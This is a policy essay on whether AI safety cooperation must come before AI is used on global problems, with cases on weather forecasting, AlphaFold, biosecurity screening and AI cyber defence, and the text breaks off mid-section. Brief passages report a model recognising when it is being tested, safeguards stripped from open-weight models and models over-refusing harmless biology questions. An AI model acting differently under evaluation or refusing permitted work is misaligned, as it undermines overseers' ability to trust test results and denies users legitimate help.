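# International cooperation on AI safety as a route to addressing global challenges

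## The claim that safety cooperation must come first

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Since 2023, many scientists, officials and former heads of government have linked that work to using AI on global challenges, which are problems such as pandemics and climate change that cross borders and that no state can solve alone. The strongest form of their view, the precondition claim, is that states must cooperate on AI safety before they can use AI well on such problems. A government that accepts this claim should put safety talks with its rivals ahead of most plans for AI in medicine or disaster relief, while one that rejects it can proceed with those plans, since waiting for the talks would only delay the benefits.

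The Elders, a group of senior statespeople, made an early version of this claim in May 2023. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* recounts that they asked world leaders for international governance that would "allow all humanity to take advantage of the opportunities of AI" while limiting its risks. Scientists returned to the idea in October 2023, when researchers from the United States, Canada, China, Britain and elsewhere in Europe held the first International Dialogue on AI Safety at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, convened it with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Their joint statement, published in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), calls global action, cooperation and capacity building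 "key to managing risk from AI and enabling humanity to share in its benefits".

That sentence ties cooperation to both aims, but "key" is weaker than "necessary", and the signatories put neither aim before the other. Their detailed proposals all concern risk, and they did not explain how the benefits would reach anyone. They wanted governments to register models above a certain capability, require independent audits, and set red lines that would trigger an immediate shutdown. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

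The more recent *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) goes further, stating that no country can address global challenges alone and calling cooperation "the most rational choice". It also criticises export controls, which are legal limits on supplying goods, software or technology to foreigners. But the need for cooperation on global challenges does not show that a safety agreement must come first. Even if no country can stop climate change alone, a country might not need such an agreement before it uses AI to help. Supporters offer three different arguments for why it would, which they seldom separate.

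### Assurance, spillover and bargain

The assurance argument is about trust.

1. A hospital, a power company or a weather service will give important work to an AI system only if it has good grounds to trust the system.
2. Most countries do not build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, so their institutions would have to rely on foreign ones.
3. These institutions will not take a foreign developer's or government's word that a model is safe. They want tests whose methods they accept.
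4. States must therefore agree on how to test AI before it can do important work across borders.

A parent buying a child's car seat made abroad reasons the same way. She cannot crash-test the seat herself, so she looks for the mark of a standard her own country recognises.

The second premise is solid. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The first premise also has support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, lists doubts about reliability and security as a barrier to the adoption of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Michael Kratsios,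 who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, firmly opposes global AI governance, but in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) he too named trust as one of two main limits on adoption in the United States.

The third premise is the weak one, because many people already use foreign AI without waiting for their governments to agree on tests. Kratsios also said that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them live outside the United States. The argument can therefore hold only for work in which a failure would be serious, and even there a state could run its own tests or rely on an ally's. An agreed test would not settle whether a model is safe either, because some models can now recognise when someone is testing them. The Singapore contributors cite the evaluator Apollo Research,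 which found so much of this awareness in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it did not regard its own results as reliable evidence of how closely the model's behaviour matched its developers' intentions.

The spillover argument concerns harm that crosses borders.

1. An AI system can do harm far from the place where someone built it or runs it.
2. Such harm can cancel gains elsewhere. A pathogen designed with the help of AI could kill more people than AI-designed vaccines save, and one notorious accident could turn the public in many countries against the technology.
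3. No state can enforce safety rules on developers in all the others.
4. The gains are therefore secure only if developers work safely wherever they build powerful systems, and that takes cooperation.

A careful tenant in a block of flats can fit smoke alarms and still lose everything because a neighbour left a pan on the stove.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* relies on both kinds of spillover, direct harm and the public unease that follows it. It compares AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on safety information and standards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) likewise gives the spread of harm across jurisdictions as a reason to prefer international agreements to domestic rules alone. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are the clearest example. Users can remove their safeguards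 fairly easily, and the Singapore Consensus estimates that these models trail the most advanced models by only 3 to 12 months.

This argument is strong for catastrophic harms, but it falls short of the precondition claim because it shows only that gains are insecure without cooperation, not that they are impossible. A better flood warning saves people tonight even if a careless laboratory causes a disaster next year. States can also limit the damage on their own, for instance by fixing vulnerable software faster. In 2026 the Singapore contributors made this kind of preparation a separate research area because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

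The bargain argument begins with the states that have little advanced AI.

1. Safety rules work well only if most states accept them, since developers can otherwise move to a country with laxer rules.
2. States without advanced AI would bear some of the cost of the rules, such as inspections and slower adoption, while most of the profit goes elsewhere.
3. They will accept the rules only in return for benefit sharing, meaning access to AI systems, computing power, skills or income from AI.
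4. States with advanced AI must therefore share benefits before they can get cooperation on safety, or at least at the same time.

A car insurer makes the same kind of offer when it gives young drivers a discount for fitting a speed-recording device that few would fit otherwise.

The bargain argument reverses the order of the precondition claim, because it holds that states must receive benefits before they will cooperate on safety. This is hard to reconcile with the assurance argument. If both are right, states will not rely on foreign AI without agreed safety tests, but they will not agree to safety rules without a share of the AI. One possible solution is to exchange benefits and safety commitments in stages, for which nuclear diplomacy is the main precedent.

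*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a modest version of the idea, an international safety research project that would publish its safety findings to the world but license its commercially valuable inventions cheaply to member states, to encourage states to join. Submissions to the United Nations give some evidence of what governments want. The UN received more than 1,500 before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had described a similar difference between regions, with policy debate focused more on opportunities in poorer countries and more on risks in richer ones.

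A ranking of priorities does not show that any government would refuse safety rules if it got nothing in exchange. The bargain also gives little incentive to the states whose developers could cause the most harm, since they already have advanced AI. Some of what poorer states ask for also has harmful or military uses, so a generous offer could increase the danger that the rules are meant to reduce.

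### Safety as a global public good

The Ditchley signatories called AI safety a "global public good", and participants in the third Dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, asked governments to recognise it as one. They also said that states should recognise each other's safety frameworks and could make market access depend on compliance with global standards. Gardels quotes their statement at length in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

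In economics, a global public good is something that all countries can use without using it up, and that no country can easily keep from others. A stable climate is an example. Ocean fish are not, because a fish that one fleet catches is gone for the rest. A satellite network isn't one either, because its owner can shut others out. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue that markets tend to supply too little safety because, as with other public goods, whoever pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit.

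Suppose that a new method for testing models costs $10 million to develop and would spare each of 20 countries $1 million in damage. Together they would save $20 million, but a country that paid the full cost alone would lose $9 million. Each country therefore does best to wait for another to pay, which economists call free-riding. But suppose that one country would save $12 million by itself. It would pay for the method even if no other country contributed, and the others would still benefit. Economists call a group with such a member a privileged group. So a global public good can sometimes be produced without an agreement.

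How much cooperation a public good needs also depends on how countries supply it. Some goods depend on everyone's total effort, as when governments cut back the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Others depend on the worst performer, as when one country fails to contain an outbreak and it spreads to the rest. The spillover argument treats AI safety as this second kind. A third kind needs only one success. If one laboratory found a dependable way to prove that a model is safe, the others could copy it. AI safety includes work of all three kinds, so a government cannot work out whom it must cooperate with just from knowing that AI safety is a public good.

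The label fits badly in other respects. Everyone affects the climate, but only a few states and firms can provide or undermine safety in frontier models. Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling safety everyone's responsibility may excuse those few too easily. A company can also patent or hide a safety method, and a government can classify one, which makes the method more like the satellite network than the climate. Governments have a motive to classify safety methods because some also make models more capable, and sharing those would help a rival. Developing countries may see safety requirements as an obstacle to their development, as many saw early demands to limit emissions.

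Blomquist and colleagues partly address this difficulty by distinguishing the good from the tools that produce it. A world at low risk from AI is a public good, since no country could be excluded from it. The test methods, computers and specialists needed to achieve it are often private, and states mostly disagree over those.

### The case for going ahead without rivals

Some powerful opponents of the precondition claim argue that a leading state, or an alliance around it, can develop AI, keep it safe and spread its benefits without its rivals. In their view, a leading state can make safety rules for its own developers without anyone else's consent. It can then supply the resulting systems to other countries, which get the benefits sooner than they would from a global negotiation. Meanwhile, export controls can slow competitors it does not trust.

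In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy, and he compared this danger to the decades when, in his view, fear held back nuclear power. Instead of global rules, he offered American AI exports, with loans from development banks and volunteers to help countries use the systems.

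Some people who take the risks of AI very seriously also want democracies to stay ahead in AI. Anthropic, an American AI company, called for this in its statement on the 2025 Paris summit. Its chief executive, Amodei, proposes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that outside testers check the most powerful models for risks such as cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control, and that the government be able to block a dangerous release. The proposal is based on American aircraft regulation, and the United States could adopt it without waiting for China. Tegmark notes that Amodei and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, call the wider strategy of an alliance of democracies an "entente".

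Such an alliance already exists for supply chains. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the minerals, energy and semiconductors on which AI depends. Seven countries initially signed its declaration, according to ITIF (2026), and 25 had signed by August 2026. In November the United States and nine other participants agreed to coordinate more closely on sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, as Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reported. The state-owned Chinese newspaper dismissed the group as an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026). China has its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed an agreement to establish in July 2026.

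These numbers show that a large alliance can form without the other side, but it may not be able to keep AI safe, because its rules do not reach the systems its rivals build. If open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, the leader's safeguards may be effective for only that long. The leader might also cut corners on safety at home because of the rivalry, and economists and others have studied this risk with formal models of races. Both sides' arguments also reflect their interests. Kratsios was promoting American exports, and China, which complains of blockades, is the main target of American export controls.

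The two camps are closer than their rhetoric suggests. An alliance is itself a form of cooperation, and the United States endorsed the New Delhi summit's voluntary declaration even while rejecting global governance. Brookings (2026) interprets the endorsement as a sign that Washington may support non-binding cooperation. Much therefore depends on which states cooperate and on what.

### Kinds of cooperation and three questions

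*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) divides cooperation into coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue an agreed goal separately, and collaboration, in which they work on it jointly. Its example of coordination is the statement that ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed in Seoul in 2024, which declared a shared intention to develop AI for good but set up no joint work. Its example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Scholars do not agree on these terms, as Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge. The distinction matters in practice because rivals can coordinate while revealing very little, but once their experts work side by side, each government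 has to consider what the other might learn.

The three arguments require different degrees of cooperation. Common test standards might satisfy the assurance argument, and parallel national rules might satisfy much of the spillover argument if each state could trust that the others were applying them. The bargain argument requires someone to hand over something of value.

Whether any of this has to come before AI can help with a shared problem depends on the facts of the case, and three questions help settle it.

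1. What cooperation did the use need? Countries may have to share data, money or equipment for a project to work, but only cooperation on safety counts in favour of the precondition claim.
2. What did rivalry do to it? Competition and national security may stop a project, delay it, restrict it to allies or leave it alone. If a project succeeds without the rival, that is evidence for the opposing view.
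3. Did it help with the shared problem? A signed declaration is not yet help. A more accurate storm warning is, and so is a repaired flaw in a hospital's software.

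## Weather forecasts, protein structures and pandemic defence

Scientists already use AI to forecast storms, predict protein shapes, and design vaccines and drugs. Weather forecasters and protein researchers relied on data-sharing arrangements, most of which predate modern AI, and did not wait for governments to agree on AI safety. Vaccine and drug design is a harder case because a model that helps design a vaccine may also help someone design a pathogen.

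### Weather models and decades of shared observations

Pinnington (2026), in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*, describes how weather services make a conventional forecast. They collect observations from satellites, balloons and ground stations, then combine them into an estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment, a step called data assimilation. A supercomputer then applies the equations of physics to that estimate to calculate future weather.

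An AI weather model replaces the calculation that a supercomputer does for a conventional forecast. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that serves 35 nations, runs one called the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). According to *MAUSAM* (2025), a test of such models on the South Asian monsoon, ECMWF first trained AIFS on the years 1979 to 2018 in ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather. To make ERA5, ECMWF ran decades of old observations through a modern forecasting system, which estimated the weather in places where nobody had taken measurements.

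During training, the model receives the recent state of the atmosphere, but not the equations of physics, and predicts the state six hours later. The training program compares this prediction with ERA5 and adjusts the model to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the model can forecast from today's conditions. A ten-day forecast takes 40 six-hour steps, each starting from the result of the one before.

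After the first day of a forecast, AIFS has substantially lower errors than ECMWF's physics-based system, according to *AIFS* (2024), the paper that introduced it. Results for the first day depend on what the forecasts are compared with. For temperatures high above the northern hemisphere, AIFS looked worse when researchers used ECMWF's own estimate of the atmosphere, and better when they used weather balloon measurements.

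ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS, the centre's AI forecasting system, has 5 to 15% lower errors than its physics-based system for most variables, in forecasts of up to 15 days. Rain forecasts gain up to a day, so a four-day AI forecast can be as good as a three-day conventional one. AIFS is also much better at predicting the paths of tropical cyclones, but it tends to underestimate their strength, which is a serious fault in a system used for storm warnings. It also misses local detail because its grid is 31 km, compared with 9 km for the physics-based system.

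AI forecasts are not always better than physics-based ones. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts run from slightly different starting points to show how uncertain the outlook is. Before any correction, the physics-based ensemble was substantially better at every range studied. Statistical correction removed much of the gap, and the remaining difference was mostly at short range. A weather service should therefore check which system is better for its own purposes before switching.

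The savings in time and energy are clearer. ECMWF reports that its AI ensemble runs more than 10 times faster than the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. *Beyond Resolution* (2025), a study of forecasting for renewable energy in the Alps, describes a regional model called Bris that produces a ten-day forecast in two to three minutes on a single graphics chip. These savings apply only to the forecast itself, because AIFS still takes its starting point from physics-based data assimilation, which needs satellites and weather stations. Pinnington describes work at ECMWF on models that would forecast directly from observations, but someone would still need to collect those observations.

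ECMWF began running its AI forecasting system, AIFS, alongside its physics-based system in February 2025, and added an ensemble of 51 AI forecasts that July (ECMWF, 2025). A second version of AIFS went live in May 2026, with the centre's first AI forecasts of waves and snow cover (ECMWF, 2026). ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system on the same day and has no plans to drop it, because it considers that system indispensable for fine detail.

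Cheap forecasts should matter most to countries that cannot afford a supercomputer. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers. *AIFS* also found that the model generally improved rainfall forecasts in the tropics, where many poorer countries are. But even a model that runs on one chip needs a starting estimate from a centre such as ECMWF, and a country with few weather stations will struggle to check the results. Forecasts also do little good unless warnings reach the people who need them.

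AI weather forecasting relied on international agreements to share data, and no agreement on AI safety preceded it. The World Meteorological Organization set up the World Weather Watch in 1963, and the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged weather observations through it during the Cold War. ERA5, a European archive of weather data that anyone can download, draws on exchanges of this kind. Despite competition between American and Chinese companies, Google DeepMind used ERA5 to train the forecasting model introduced in *GraphCast* (2022), and the Chinese company Huawei used it to train Pangu-Weather.

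The assurance argument has some force here, because an official must know that a forecast is reliable before telling people to leave their homes. But anyone can compare a forecast with the weather a few days later. ECMWF publishes such comparisons, and representatives of its member states review them every year. Weather services developed these checks for physics-based forecasts and could apply them to AI forecasts without a new treaty.

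Spillover is a much smaller concern. If one country adopts a bad weather model, its own people get bad warnings, but its neighbours' forecasts are no worse. The neighbours' forecasts would get worse if that country stopped sharing its observations.

### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does in the body and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from a gene, but measuring the shape can take months or years of laboratory work.

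AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. It first searches for related proteins in other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across many species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. AlphaFold combines these clues with patterns from known structures to predict the position of each part of the protein, and estimates how reliable each prediction is.

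The known structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which researchers around the world have contributed since 1971. Scientific journals generally require researchers to deposit a new structure there before they publish it. Many models besides AlphaFold have benefited from the archive. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by the research group Epoch AI, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Of the 1,009 with information on their training data, 159 used the Protein Data Bank, more than any other source. Epoch AI also concludes that a shortage of good data limits progress in the field more than a shortage of computing power does.

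Google DeepMind shared its protein structure predictions with researchers through the AlphaFold Database, which it launched in 2021 with the European Bioinformatics Institute, part of the intergovernmental European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL). EMBL says the database contains predictions for more than 200 million proteins. These help fill a gap, because scientists have measured the shapes of far fewer proteins than they have sequenced. The partners have since invited specialist communities to contribute their own datasets, particularly for less-studied organisms. In March 2026 they added millions of protein complexes, which are groups of proteins that work together.

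By then the database had more than 3.4 million users in 190 countries, according to EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database*. Gülen (2026), in *DeepMind’s AlphaFold Database hits 3 million researchers milestone*, reports that two Google executives said over a third of users live in low- and middle-income countries. These numbers come from the organisations behind the database and measure access rather than cures. A predicted shape can save a researcher one slow step, but a new medicine still needs laboratory work and clinical trials.

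Like weather forecasting, AlphaFold needed cooperation on data. Scientists had to deposit their protein structures, and a company and a public institute had to agree to publish the predictions. No government made this cooperation conditional on an AI safety agreement. Rivalry between countries has not stopped them from collaborating on biological AI models either. The United States and China together produce most of these models, and Epoch AI found that 29% of those with known developers were built by organisations from more than one country.

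AlphaFold carries some risk. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) say in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that tools like it mainly make existing biology easier to understand, while models that generate new proteins or whole genomes raise more direct concerns. But the two kinds of tool are closely related. Epoch AI counted seven models that developers made by further training a version of AlphaFold.

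### Why biological design models are dual-use

AI models can now help designers of vaccines and drugs predict how a change to a protein will affect it, or design a new protein that attaches to a chosen target. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, notes that such insights once took years of experiments, and warns that the same models could help someone develop a new pathogen or get around existing medicines. For example, a model that predicts how a virus might escape immunity could help a company update its vaccine before a new variant spreads, but an attacker would want the same prediction. Since the model does the same calculation for both, its developer cannot easily remove the harmful use and keep the useful one.

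AI biological tools vary greatly in how dangerous they are. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 of the most advanced ones and put 13 in their highest category of concern, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

Capabilities are also changing quickly. In April 2025 the American National Academy of Sciences judged that biological AI tools could not design a virus from scratch. That assessment was soon out of date. Five months later, researchers published the first working AI-generated virus genomes, according to *ADAPT*, a proposal for detecting such threats. Those viruses infect bacteria, not people, and were similar enough to a natural virus for existing checks to recognise them.

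The Belfer Center at Harvard traces the risk to a combination of advanced AI models, biological datasets and the manufacturing that turns a design into physical material. Each is useful by itself, and governments and companies can safeguard all three by withholding dangerous data, limiting who can use a model, and checking DNA orders.

### Withheld data and limited access

The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left viral proteins out of one version. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, report that both models then did worse on tasks involving viruses. But when some of these researchers trained Evo 2 further on the kind of data its developers had withheld, it regained some of the missing ability.

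Leaving data out of one model is a weak safeguard if anyone can download both the model and the data. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose controlling the data itself, which they would sort into five levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions, while the highest covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous. Approved researchers would work with the most sensitive data inside a secure computer system and could take out only results that had passed a check. England's OpenSAFELY already lets researchers analyse health records this way, though not to train large AI models.

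The proposal assumes that a model needs specialised data to gain dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict from genetic sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. If future models can predict more dangerous properties this way, the levels would need revision. The controls would also have to be international to work well, because a researcher who cannot get a dataset from one country's archive may find it in another's.

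Developers can also limit access to the model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can train it to refuse dangerous requests and can close suspicious accounts. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that specialised biological models cannot assess a user's intent or refuse a request, so most of the protection has to come from outside the model.

Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 95% of the leading general-purpose language models in its collection but for only 1.4% of the other biological models. Many of those other models probably pose little danger and need no safeguards. But about 23% of all the models in the collection are open-weight, which makes some safeguards easy to remove.

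### Screening DNA orders

A digital design can cause an outbreak only if someone turns it into physical material. Most laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies, which gives those companies a chance to stop dangerous orders. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. They also check who the customer is, and refuse or report orders they cannot explain.

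The software does well on straightforward cases. NIST, the American standards agency, sent a set of sequences to the developers of several screening tools without telling them which sequences were dangerous. Every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous ones and classified more than 97% of all sequences correctly, according to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence*.

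Screening is less reliable in practice. Zakaria and colleagues cite an exercise in which researchers posed as a suspicious customer, and nearly all the companies they tried failed to stop the order. AI makes screening harder because it can design sequences that look less like known threats. Even Monrad, Janika and Tessa, who work on screening at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, accept in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that it may become less robust than they had hoped. They are supporting better software in response, and have started to look at other points where a supplier could stop an attacker, such as automated laboratories.

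Until recently, American rules on synthetic DNA relied heavily on suppliers to vouch for themselves. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, which NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use software that NIST has verified, check their customers and report flagged orders. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

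The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, and NIST's part in it depends on money that Congress may not provide. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy as a start (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*), while Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it applies only inside the United States.

Other governments have done less or are still deciding. The table combines the new American policy with the survey of other countries in Mehta and Hopkins (2026), *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

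| Place | Rule on screening DNA orders | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federally funded researchers must use certified suppliers | Issued; full force in October 2027 |
| European Union | All suppliers must screen, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue | Proposed; adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Suppliers must screen | Bill stalled |
| United Kingdom | Guidance for suppliers and customers | Voluntary |
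| China | No national rule | Some large suppliers screen voluntarily |
| India | No national rule | No national policy |

### Whether safeguards slow useful research

Critics object that safeguards delay research that would protect people in a pandemic. Withheld data is the clearest example, since a version of Evo 2 that performs poorly on human viruses is less useful to vaccine developers as well as to attackers. Esvelt expects the new American screening policy to create a great deal of work for biosafety staff at universities and other institutions. An overly cautious AI model can also refuse to help a student with ordinary biology, so SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tests whether models answer harmless questions as well as whether they refuse dangerous ones.

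Supporters reply that well-designed safeguards affect very little research. Christine Wormuth of NTI argues that mandatory screening would build on what responsible companies already do and would not slow science. Monrad and colleagues list cheap and easy access for legitimate customers as one of their four goals for 2030. Zakaria and colleagues cite studies of Britain and the European Union suggesting that the benefits of screening could outweigh its costs, even after accounting for the concerns of suppliers and researchers.

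The industry's support for mandatory screening also suggests that the costs are bearable. In June 2026 leaders of American DNA companies and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). But the signatories have a stake in such rules. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies can comply more easily than small ones, and so may gain from them.

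The reply is more convincing for screening than for withheld data. A legitimate customer who passes a check still gets the DNA, but a researcher who cannot use a dataset may have no substitute. Bloomfield and colleagues try to limit this problem by restricting only a narrow range of new data and lifting the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak. That exemption would help once an outbreak had begun, but vaccine developers also need data beforehand. For that, they would have to rely on the secure computer systems, which governments would need to pay for and open to qualified foreigners. Otherwise the restrictions would most harm scientists in poorer countries, who are the least likely to have such systems at home.

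Some safeguards require very little of researchers. Google DeepMind has developed SynthID Bio, an experimental watermark that identifies a protein as AI-generated without impairing its function. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents it as a way for DNA companies to be more confident about what they ship. However, it can help only with designs from tools that apply the watermark, and an attacker would have good reason to use a different tool.

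### How a gap in one country exposes others

A buyer refused by DNA suppliers that screen orders can still turn to one that doesn't, perhaps in another country. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. More may screen without advertising it, but researchers interviewed in 15 African countries described little or no screening by the suppliers they used. The usual reason was a lack of clear rules, not opposition to screening.

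Free-riding makes the gap harder to close, because a DNA supplier that skips the checks can charge less and deliver faster than one that runs them. A pathogen made with material from such a supplier could spread even to countries where every supplier runs the checks.

The spillover argument therefore applies much better to pandemic defence than to weather or protein structures. Even in pandemic defence, though, researchers can use AI without waiting for governments to agree on safeguards. Developers have released more than a thousand biological models since September 2024, nearly all without documented safeguards.

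Partial cooperation is also more useful than it appears in the example of the shops. If the nine shops that refused the teenager also warned the police, each attempt would raise his risk of being caught before he reached the tenth. Zakaria and colleagues similarly argue that deterrence grows disproportionately as more suppliers take part. They recommend that governments first help suppliers adopt basic checks and leave the most advanced methods for later, since demanding too much at the start could drive away suppliers in poorer countries.

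A large country can also spread safeguards without negotiating. The United States buys about 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers that want those customers have to follow American rules. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American requirements could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. Their estimate assumes that the rules cover the whole American market, but the November policy covers only federally funded buyers. Two bills before Congress would extend screening to the rest.

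The United States has also used its own rules against risky research abroad. When it issued a policy on high-risk biology in July 2026, National Institutes of Health director Jay Bhattacharya listed "international research lacking appropriate oversight" among the kinds of research too risky to pursue (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). Countries can also prepare for outbreaks. Gronvall wants more money for vaccine research and hospital readiness, which would help against natural pandemics too.

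Market pressure and national rules cannot replace every kind of cooperation. If a supplier in one country turns away a suspicious customer, suppliers elsewhere need to know before that customer tries them. Mehta and Hopkins find that mistrust between the United States and China can hinder such warnings. Yet the large Chinese suppliers BGI and Tsingke Biotech have joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group led by American companies, and say they screen orders to its standards. Rivalry has hindered common standards less than it has hindered the sharing of information about particular customers.

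## Cyber defence and the American export order of June 2026

Cyber defence poses the same problem as vaccine design, since an AI model that finds a weakness in a program can help someone fix the weakness or exploit it. In June 2026 the American government responded by barring all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries, from using Anthropic's two most capable models. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), this was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

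### Why software flaws cross borders

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers did not intend, such as read a hospital's patient records. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the mistake, and a patch is the maker's repair. A flaw that attackers learn of before the maker does is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

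Few organisations write much of their own software. A hospital in Kenya, a bank in Ohio and a water company in France may run the same operating system and many of the same free components, so one flaw in that shared software can expose all three. Once someone writes a patch, operators in every country can use it, although each still has to install it.

AI has made security flaws much easier to find. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the number recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also about doubled, to roughly 1,400 so far in 2026.

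Large companies can use AI to speed up repairs too. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). But many widely used free programs depend on a few volunteers, who must confirm each report, write a patch and check that it breaks nothing else.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has run into this bottleneck. The programme gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding flaws, for defensive work. It began in early April with 50 partners, including the American government. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries (Bellan, 2026, *Anthropic scales Claude Mythos to critical infrastructure in 15+ countries*). By then Mythos had found thousands of zero-days.

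Repairs came much more slowly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that maintainers had received but not marked as fixed, a repair rate of about 4%. Some of the other reports may be recent, and the ledger may be missing some repairs, but until someone repairs a flaw, an attacker with a similar model may find it too.

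### A voluntary review before release

The American approach that emerged in the summer of 2026 is formally voluntary, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, describes it as licensing in practice. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

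The order directed agencies to design a framework under which a developer could give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The developer and the government would choose those partners together. The National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models were powerful enough for the framework to cover.

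The order also addressed the repair bottleneck by setting up a clearinghouse in which government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would confirm reported flaws and decide which to patch first. It asked agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools. The order has no provision for foreign organisations to become trusted partners, though it does not bar them.

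The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in this design. A developer can decline to take part, and a government that collects details of so many models and flaws becomes a tempting target for hackers.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted Glasswing partners could use it.

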